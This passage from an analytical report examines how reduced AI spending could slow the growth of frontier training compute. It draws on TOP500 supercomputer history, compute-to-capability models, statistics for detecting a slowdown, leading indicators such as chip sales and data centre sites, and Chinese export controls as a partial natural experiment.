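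| List | Combined speed (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | Growth per year since the row above | Shortfall from the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 223 | | none |
| June 2014 | 274 | 1.2x | 1.5-fold |
| June 2018 | 1,210 | 1.45x | 4-fold |
| June 2024 | 8,210 | 1.4x | 22-fold |
| June 2026 | 18,740 | 1.5x | 32-fold |
| November 2026 | 19,570 | 1.1x | 40-fold |

Growth recovered a little after its very slow first year but never returned to 1.84x, so the slope of the trend changed. Catching up would have required growth above 1.84x for a sustained period. Much of the improvement between 2024 and 2026 came from one machine, LineShine, a Chinese computer that entered the list in June 2026 and accounted for nearly three fifths of that half-year's increase.

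The TOP500 slowdown is relevant to a fall in AI spending because it came from slower growth in the number of processors per machine. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015), by the list's editors Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, divides growth into the speed of each processor and the number of processors in a new machine. It excludes machines with special processors such as graphics chips. Speed per processor kept growing about 1.45x a year, but growth in the number of processors fell from 1.29x a year to 1.07x after 2008. Together, the later rates give 1.55x a year, which is how fast the slowest machine on the list improved after 2008, compared with 1.91x before. Growth in the list's average speed slowed later, from about 2013.

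Chips therefore kept improving much as before, but owners almost stopped increasing the number in each machine. Money is an obvious reason. The Next Platform describes supercomputer growth as "limited as much by budgets as by technology". Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, found no definitive cause. Larger machines need more electricity, which leaves less money for hardware, and an owner that has used all the power available in a building has to construct another building or wait for more efficient chips. Owners also kept their machines longer, and the average time a system spent on the TOP500 list had tripled since 2008. Feldman expected slower growth to be the "new normal" until some new technology came along.

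A new source of growth did appear, but largely outside the list. In November 2026 only 27 of the 500 machines were new, by far the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). The organisers think growth has moved to AI data centers, whose owners have made memory and other components hard to get, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). So part of the 40-fold shortfall comes from computers that nobody entered in the ranking.

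The first five years are better evidence, because AI still used too little hardware to divert much from other uses. Until 2016, even large training runs used no more than about 100 graphics chips. Yet by June 2018 the list was fourfold below its old trend. This shows that growth did not return on its own to a trend that had held for twenty years. The list does not show what happens when generous funding returns after a slump, since the buyers of these machines never went back to enlarging them at the old pace.

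### When slower progress discourages investors

A slowdown in training compute can also cause further slowdown. Smaller training runs improve models less, so the developer earns less than it had hoped and has less money for its next supercomputer. If investors fund growth in tenfold steps, as Epoch AI expects, a developer with disappointing results from one step could fail to get funding for the next.

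A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose training compute falls behind its trend by a factor of 2 in one year, and that a fraction f of each year's setback repeats in the following year, measured on a logarithmic scale. The setbacks add up to

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

times the first one. If f is 0.3, the twofold shortfall grows to 2.7-fold. If f is 0.5, it grows to fourfold, and if f is 0.8, to 32-fold (arithmetic). As long as f is below 1, growth eventually returns to its old rate and the result is still a level shift, only a larger one than the original cut. If f reaches 1, each bad year leads to another just as bad, and growth doesn't recover.

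Nobody has measured f for AI developers. It depends on how strongly compute affects what models can do, how strongly that affects revenue, and how closely investment follows revenue. Revenue may depend only weakly on what models can do, because a company can win new customers for a model it has already trained. Of the three relationships, researchers have studied the effect of compute on what models can do most carefully.

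### From compute to capability

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure capability by the time horizon, a metric introduced by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3x a year. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

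Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

H = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function. In the second, developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. If experiments grow steadily, A settles at a steady growth rate too. That requires the top and bottom of the fraction to grow equally fast, so

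growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments receive steady shares of a developer's compute, C and E both grow at the same rate g. Let γ be the percentage by which H rises when A × C rises by 1 percent. Then

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ / β) × g

The time horizon H and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, H's growth rate will be proportional to compute's, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve H's. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop improving.

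The result depends heavily on the second equation, which assumes that only experiments improve algorithms. This assumption rules out AI systems improving their own software ever faster on the same hardware. The three researchers acknowledge this and also try a version in which human researchers contribute. In that version, if staff grows at OpenAI's past rate, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

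To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with much the same methods, so compute varies while the algorithms hardly do. If γ is constant, time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. This roughly held. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after correcting for large models trained on too little data for their size. The slope of 0.454 means that ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 (arithmetic).

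Two families are a small sample, and the researchers inferred the Qwen time horizons from scores on other tests. They measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also levelled off somewhat for the largest models. More importantly, the test holds algorithms fixed, so it supports the first equation but cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, as the second equation assumes.

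The researchers then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028 even though no budgets are cut. Under this forecast, systems that complete a month-long task half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks are delayed more because more of the progress they require happens at the slower pace. If γ falls as compute grows, as the levelling-off might suggest, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

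Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend behind these dates. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. Some milestones could therefore arrive before compute slows, and the slowdown would delay them little or not at all. The theory also doesn't fully explain the faster growth. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. At the old ratio between compute growth and time-horizon growth, that works out to time horizons doubling about every six months, which leaves much of the acceleration unexplained. Better post-training methods for reasoning models are a likely cause.

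### Progress on a tenth of the compute

A developer that loses compute keeps its existing models and methods and can go on improving them. An extension of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI research speeds up as AI systems take over more of it, estimates how much this helps. It measures capability by adding up all the operations a company has used for training, each weighted by the efficiency of the algorithms at the time. When the company's compute falls tenfold, this total at first grows a tenth as fast. Its growth then partly recovers, because better algorithms make each new operation more useful.

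If the tenfold cut slows research on algorithms by a factor m, the eventual slowdown N is approximately

N = m^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

where β again sets how much harder each further improvement becomes. With a large β, better algorithms offer little relief and N approaches 10. With β near zero, N is close to m. Interviews and surveys behind the model suggest that m is about 2.5. N is then 5 if β is 1, and 6.3 if β is 2 (arithmetic).

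Simulations with a range of assumptions give a median slowdown of about six times, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. This is relative to a company whose compute stays constant, at a time when AI systems already do much of the research. Under conditions closer to the present, the median drops to about five. The model treats training as one continuous run, but real developers sometimes have to restart from scratch. Restarting takes far longer with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown may be larger.

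If investment fell, a freeze in compute would be more realistic than a tenfold cut. Under one set of assumptions, freezing compute at the start of 2027 delays the full automation of programming from 2030 to 2039, while freezing it at the start of 2029 delays it only until early 2031. These dates are highly speculative, but they illustrate how a developer that has built up a large stock of chips and capable AI assistants before a slump can keep making progress for longer.

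Some algorithmic improvements also work without large machines. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* combined three such techniques in a small model and reached the same performance with about 3.5 times less compute. Training compute growing at 4x a year would take about 11 months to increase by that factor, but developers who already use these techniques would not gain from them again.

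Slower compute growth does seem to weaken investment, but less than strict proportionality suggests. Whitfill and colleagues are probably right that algorithms improve more slowly when developers can run fewer experiments. But algorithms could still improve, and a company with somewhat better models each year would still have something new to sell. Its revenue could recover and pay for larger machines again.

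Better algorithms would not necessarily bring training compute back to its old trend. Developers short of compute might look harder for efficient methods. Some of those methods would make very large training runs more productive, which would give developers a reason to build more supercomputers. Others would let a company match its rivals with a smaller run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. AI capabilities could then return to their old trend while training compute stayed well below its own.

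## What evidence would show which kind of slowdown is under way?

Data on training runs alone would take years to show whether growth had slowed permanently. Few models come close to the frontier in any year, and estimates of their compute are rough. A level shift and a full catch-up also look the same until growth resumes. Orders for factories, buildings and chips change sooner, but they show what companies plan to build, which may not match how much compute they use for training.

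### How long the training data would take

A line fitted to the logarithm of training compute gives a growth rate with a margin of error. The typical error in the slope, called the standard error, is

standard error = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here σ is the typical distance of a model from the line in orders of magnitude, tᵢ is the release date of model i in years, and t̄ is the average release date. If r models a year come out at even intervals for T years, this is approximately

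standard error ≈ σ × √(12 / (r × T³))

Because T is cubed, waiting longer reduces the error more than finding extra models does. Doubling the period divides the error by 2.8, while doubling the number of models per year divides it by only 1.4.

Suppose growth in training compute falls from 4x to 2x a year, or from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. With five frontier models a year and a scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude around the trend, the standard error of the estimated growth rate after one year is 0.46, which is larger than the fall itself. By the usual rule, an estimate counts as a change only if it differs from the old rate by at least two standard errors. A fall of this size reaches that threshold after a little over two years, but the test would still miss the slowdown about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 2.7 years of data. The standard error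 and the waiting times are calculated from the values assumed here.

Models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute should have a scatter of about 0.3 if they are spread evenly over that range. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a historical median of only three such models a year. The scatter is much wider for the ten largest models at each date. When Epoch AI tested its fitted lines on held-out models, the mean squared error was about 0.5, or a scatter of about 0.7 if the errors are in base-10 logarithms, as the widths of its confidence intervals suggest.

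The table shows the calculated number of years of data an analyst would need in each case to reach two standard errors if growth starts at 4x a year.

| Models included | Scatter (orders of magnitude) | Models per year | Fall to 3x | Fall to 2x | Fall to 1.3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 0.3 | 5 | 3.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 0.3 | 3 | 4.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |
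| Ten largest at each date | 0.7 | 5 | 6.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |

These times assume that each model's error is independent of the others. In practice, errors may be correlated because several models come from one machine, or because an analyst assumes the same wrong utilisation for all of a developer's models. If the correlation between one model's error and the next is 0.5, the two years become about three. An analyst who knew exactly when the slowdown began could cut the two years to about 16 months by starting the new line where the old one ended. But the date is rarely so clear. Epoch AI could narrow the date of the break around 2018 only to a range of almost three years.

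Data from Epoch AI suggest that the longer waits are realistic. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.4x a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. More than two years of data were therefore compatible with both a severe slowdown and a return to the pace of the mid-2010s.

Telling a catch-up from a level shift takes longer still, because the two differ only once growth resumes. After the two-year standstill in the earlier example, training compute grows about 10x a year in a full catch-up and 4x in a level shift. With five models a year and a scatter of 0.3, an analyst could tell these apart about 21 months after growth resumed, or nearly four years after it stopped. By the same arithmetic, distinguishing a slower catch-up of 5x a year from a level shift would take four and a half years from when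 growth resumed.

The delay between spending and training adds to the wait. After the two-year gap in approvals described earlier, the first very large site opens in 2031. Telling which kind of slowdown is under way would take two years of models from that site, so the answer would not be clear until 2033.

### Earlier signals

Plans for new chip factories give the longest warning, because a factory takes four to five years to build. Epoch AI estimates how many silicon wafers, how much memory and how much advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory) the leading chip designers use. It found that packaging and memory, not processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Plans for more wafers would therefore have been a poor guide to how many finished chips buyers could get. All such plans reflect suppliers' forecasts of demand, which can be wrong.

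Permits, power contracts and satellite images of building work come next, giving one to three years' warning. Based on such evidence, Epoch AI expected in June 2026 that no site would have meaningfully more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a site in Cedar Rapids to take the lead in November 2027 with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, followed by Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 with 3.7 million. The record may therefore stand still for about a year, which could be mistaken for a slowdown even if no company has cut its plans.

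If the sites open on time, Epoch AI will consider the record back on trend, which is a generous reading. Extrapolating growth of 3.3x a year from August 2024 gives about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. That is 1.4 times Hyperion's capacity and would put Hyperion near the lower edge of the 90 percent range. A year's delay at both sites would look much more like a real slowdown.

Companies' spending plans and order books cover the next year or two. The think tank IFP reports that in early 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected to sell at least $1 trillion of the company's two newest generations of chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand. If customers cancelled orders while supply was this tight, Nvidia could sell the chips to others, so its order book would shrink before its sales fell. The order book would also shrink if Nvidia delivered faster, so comparing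 it with deliveries is necessary to tell whether demand has weakened.

Chip sales figures measure actual purchases and come out every quarter. They also vary less around their trend than training runs do. If quarterly figures typically lie within 25 percent of their trend, a fall in growth from 2.5x to 1.3x a year would show up after about 14 months (this report's calculation). But sales of a single product can mislead. According to Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's sales of H100 and H200 chips fell 14 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Customers were moving to the faster B200, and combined unit sales of the three chips rose 11 percent.

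Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster. If it doubled every quarter, it would grow 16x a year, which nobody expects. Trade statistics are available monthly, but they are no smoother. The value of AI-related imports in a series compiled by the Federal Reserve (2026) fell 17 percent from January to February 2022.

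Chip rental prices respond within weeks. They rise when developers want more chips than they can get and fall when chips are idle, so they are better evidence of a slowdown's cause than of its path. Newly opened sites give the least advance warning, but they are the most direct evidence of what a developer can train on.

The table shows how each signal would probably behave after the initial fall. The times in brackets are roughly how much warning each signal would give before the largest training runs change.

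| Signal | Full catch-up | Level shift | Slope change | Ceiling | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories, packaging and memory (2 to 5 years) | Suppliers expand faster than before | Expansion resumes at the old rate from a smaller base | Expansion stays slower | Suppliers may still expand to serve other uses | Epoch AI's AI Chip Components, suppliers' reports |
| Power contracts and construction (1 to 3 years) | Planned sites return to the old trend line | Planned sites grow at the old rate but open late | Planned sites grow more slowly | Companies plan more sites of the same size | Epoch AI's AI Data Centers, permits |
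| Spending plans (1 to 2 years) | Growth above the old rate for years | Growth back at the old rate | Growth stays lower | Spending on the largest machine stays flat or falls | Companies' quarterly reports |
| Chip sales (about a year) | Computing power sold grows faster than 2.5x a year | Growth returns to 2.5x | Growth settles below 2.5x | Total sales may still grow | Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales, Nvidia's results |
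| Rental prices (months) | Sharp rise as developers compete for chips | Return to the usual range | Low if demand is weak, high if chips are scarce | Low if demand is weak, high if chips are scarce | Press reports, cloud price lists |
| New sites (months) | The record grows faster than 3.3x a year | Growth returns to 3.3x | Growth settles below 3.3x | No new record | Epoch AI's AI Data Centers |

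The public data are weakest on power contracts and rental prices, for which Epoch AI lists no dataset. Even the data on the largest site include only ten past observations. When Epoch AI varied each site's size and opening date within the likely range of error, most of the fitted growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. A slowdown from 3.3x to 2.3x a year could therefore go unnoticed for some time.

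These signals can show a recovery in orders or construction a year or more before a larger model comes out, but none of them can distinguish a catch-up from a level shift before the recovery begins. A ceiling is harder to recognise because it may apply only to the largest machine, while companies keep buying chips for many smaller ones.

### What can make growth look slower or faster

Missing data can look like a slowdown. Of 70 notable models released in 2023, only 44 had known training compute. Grok 4, which has the largest public estimate of training compute, came out in July 2025, so the known record has not risen for 17 months. At growth of 4x a year, it would have risen about sevenfold in that time.

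Estimating training compute from test scores may hide a real slowdown. If better algorithms raise scores while compute stays the same, the estimates may show growth in compute that did not happen. Epoch AI used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o. These were a small part of its dataset, and it found that using the method barely changed the result. The method would matter more for the closed models of 2026, since analysts have little other evidence of their training compute.

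The number of models above a fixed compute threshold is also a poor sign of a slowdown. In a pessimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumed that companies would finish the supercomputers they were already building and then stop raising investment in the largest one. The number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would still grow from about 10 at the start of 2027 to 61 by 2030, because smaller developers would pass a threshold that the leaders had passed years before.

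Measured growth in training compute depends on whether reinforcement learning is counted. If a developer increases post-training from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent, total training compute nearly doubles, but a series that counts only pre-training stays flat. An analyst also has to decide how to treat the compute a model uses to produce its own practice material. Epoch AI left the two AlphaGo programs out of its trend partly because of such compute. Reasoning models also use compute for attempts at problems during training, so excluding it now could remove much of the recent growth.

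A change of number format can alter the growth trend for several years. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits shorter formats with an eightfold improvement over ten years, or about 1.2x a year. New formats have taken three to four years to spread widely. If a new format doubles a chip's speed, it multiplies growth by 1.2x to 1.3x a year while developers adopt it. Once they have all adopted it, growth of 4x a year falls to between 3.2x and 3.4x, even though nobody has spent less (arithmetic). Sources also measure speed in different formats, so joining the 16-bit series from Pilz and colleagues to Epoch AI's 8-bit site data could create a false break in the trend.

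The size of the largest site can also become a poor indicator of the size of the largest training run. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. If developers linked more sites each year, training compute could keep growing after individual sites stopped growing.

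A single large model can hide a slowdown. Suppose growth has fallen to 2x a year and ten models come out at even intervals over two years. If the last one uses ten times the compute that this trend predicts, the fitted growth rate rises to 3.7x a year, almost the old trend (arithmetic). Grok 4 could have this effect in a short series. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Refitting the trend with each model left out in turn would show whether the result depends on one of them.

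### Did lower spending cause it?

Even a well-measured slowdown in training compute may have little to do with the budget. If customers lose interest in better models, a developer has less money for machines and also less reason to train a large model. Spending and training compute then fall together, and comparing the two would exaggerate the effect of the budget cut alone.

Suppose weak demand lowers the growth of a developer's spending from 2x to 1.5x a year. By itself, this would reduce the growth of its training compute from 4x to 3x a year. If the developer also cuts the share of its machines used for its largest run by a third each year, growth falls to 2x. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller share would account for more than half of the slowdown, and the smaller budget growth for the rest (arithmetic).

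Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of spending on research computing at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer can therefore double or halve its largest run by spending less or more on experiments, without changing its total research computing budget.

Growth in training compute can also slow while spending keeps rising, for instance when training runs stop getting longer, which Epoch AI expects around 2027. If spending levelled off in 2028, as UBS forecasts, the two effects would be hard to separate. An analyst would need to know each run's duration and chip count as well as its total FLOP.

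The order of events and the path of AI revenue can help identify the cause of a slowdown. If developers shrink their largest runs before they have fewer chips than planned, a lack of hardware can't be the direct cause. When customers lose interest, revenue weakens and chips stand idle. When lenders withdraw, revenue may keep growing while developers cancel orders. A shortage of memory or power leaves both revenue and chip rental prices high. These patterns can mix, since a developer that loses its funding may rent out chips and lower the rental price others receive.

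A better test would be a cut in investment that has nothing to do with demand for AI models. If one cloud company had to stop building AI supercomputers because of trouble elsewhere in its business, a researcher could compare the developers that depended on it with similar developers that did not. This comparison would measure the effect on individual developers, but it would miss the effect of a general slump on chip prices and chip progress.

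### Chinese developers under export controls

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This created something close to an experiment, because Chinese developers lost access to the best chips while developers elsewhere could keep buying them.

Epoch AI compared Chinese models with models from elsewhere, using data up to January 2025. It took the ten largest models at each date in each group and kept those that process language, including those that also handle other material such as images. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 from elsewhere. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9x a year in China and 4.8x a year elsewhere. At these rates, the gap would have widened about threefold between the start of the controls and the end of the data.

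Epoch AI's best fit puts the slowdown in Chinese training compute growth in October 2021, a year before the US export controls on AI chips, which makes a lack of hardware a less likely cause of the change in slope. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Chinese developers had been catching up with larger models abroad and slowed as they got closer. Language models in general slowed in the same way around 2020.

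The size of the difference also depends on the method. If Epoch AI had always chosen the fit with the lowest BIC, its growth estimates would have been 3.5x a year in China and 4.3x elsewhere. Those rates imply that the gap widened by a factor of only 1.6 during the controls. Using only the largest model at each date gives 3.1x and 4.2x.

More basically, the method could hardly have detected an effect of the controls. It allowed at most one break in each group, so a break in 2021 ruled out another in 2022. It also excluded sudden drops, one form of level shift, in advance as implausible at the frontier. The study shows that Chinese developers' training compute grew more slowly than others', but not whether the controls affected that growth.

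The controls restricted supply. Nvidia designed three slower chips, the A800, H800 and H20, to sell in China within the rules. Epoch AI estimates that it sold A800s and H800s equivalent to about 146,000 H100s in 2023, and H20s equivalent to about 144,000 H100s in 2024. Its sales of H100s and H200s tripled over the same period (totals and growth calculated from the quarterly estimates). If Chinese developers had depended only on the three slower chips, their annual supply would have stopped growing.

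They had other sources, however. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally permit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power inside China, at least by advertised speed. The Federal Reserve treats figures for Chinese machines as lower bounds because outsiders know little about them.

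These sources help explain how training compute could keep growing about threefold a year. They also make the experiment a test of expensive and unreliable supply rather than a complete stop. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of that site at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $79,000 each. The cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site works out to about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If the two sites are typical, a developer using Huawei's chips gets over a third less computing power for its money, much as if its hardware budget had been cut by that amount.

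A chip shortage has some effects that a budget cut does not. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. A developer short only of money would have kept its familiar chips and software and bought fewer new chips.

Chinese developers were also short of money. In testimony to a US House committee, Chan attributed the shortage of compute at Chinese developers, particularly startups, to export controls combined with limited capital. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. Some of them might have trained smaller models even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. Comparing them with developers elsewhere can't separate the effect of export controls from that of limited capital, because developers elsewhere had both more chips and more revenue.

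A shortage of chips is therefore only partly comparable to a shortage of money. A developer that can't buy chips can still spend money on renting them abroad, on researchers who make training more efficient, or on chips at a higher price, while one that has run out of money can't do any of these. Chinese developers could also use rented and smuggled chips to benefit from progress at Nvidia that other customers had paid for. If spending fell worldwide, there would be no outside group of customers to pay for that progress.

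The difference matters most for the recovery. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would add more computing power than the country could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the shipment would more than double its stock, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent. If Chinese training runs then grew faster than those elsewhere, this would be good evidence that developers catch up when they get chips and can pay for them, but developers recovering from a funding slump would still have to find the money.
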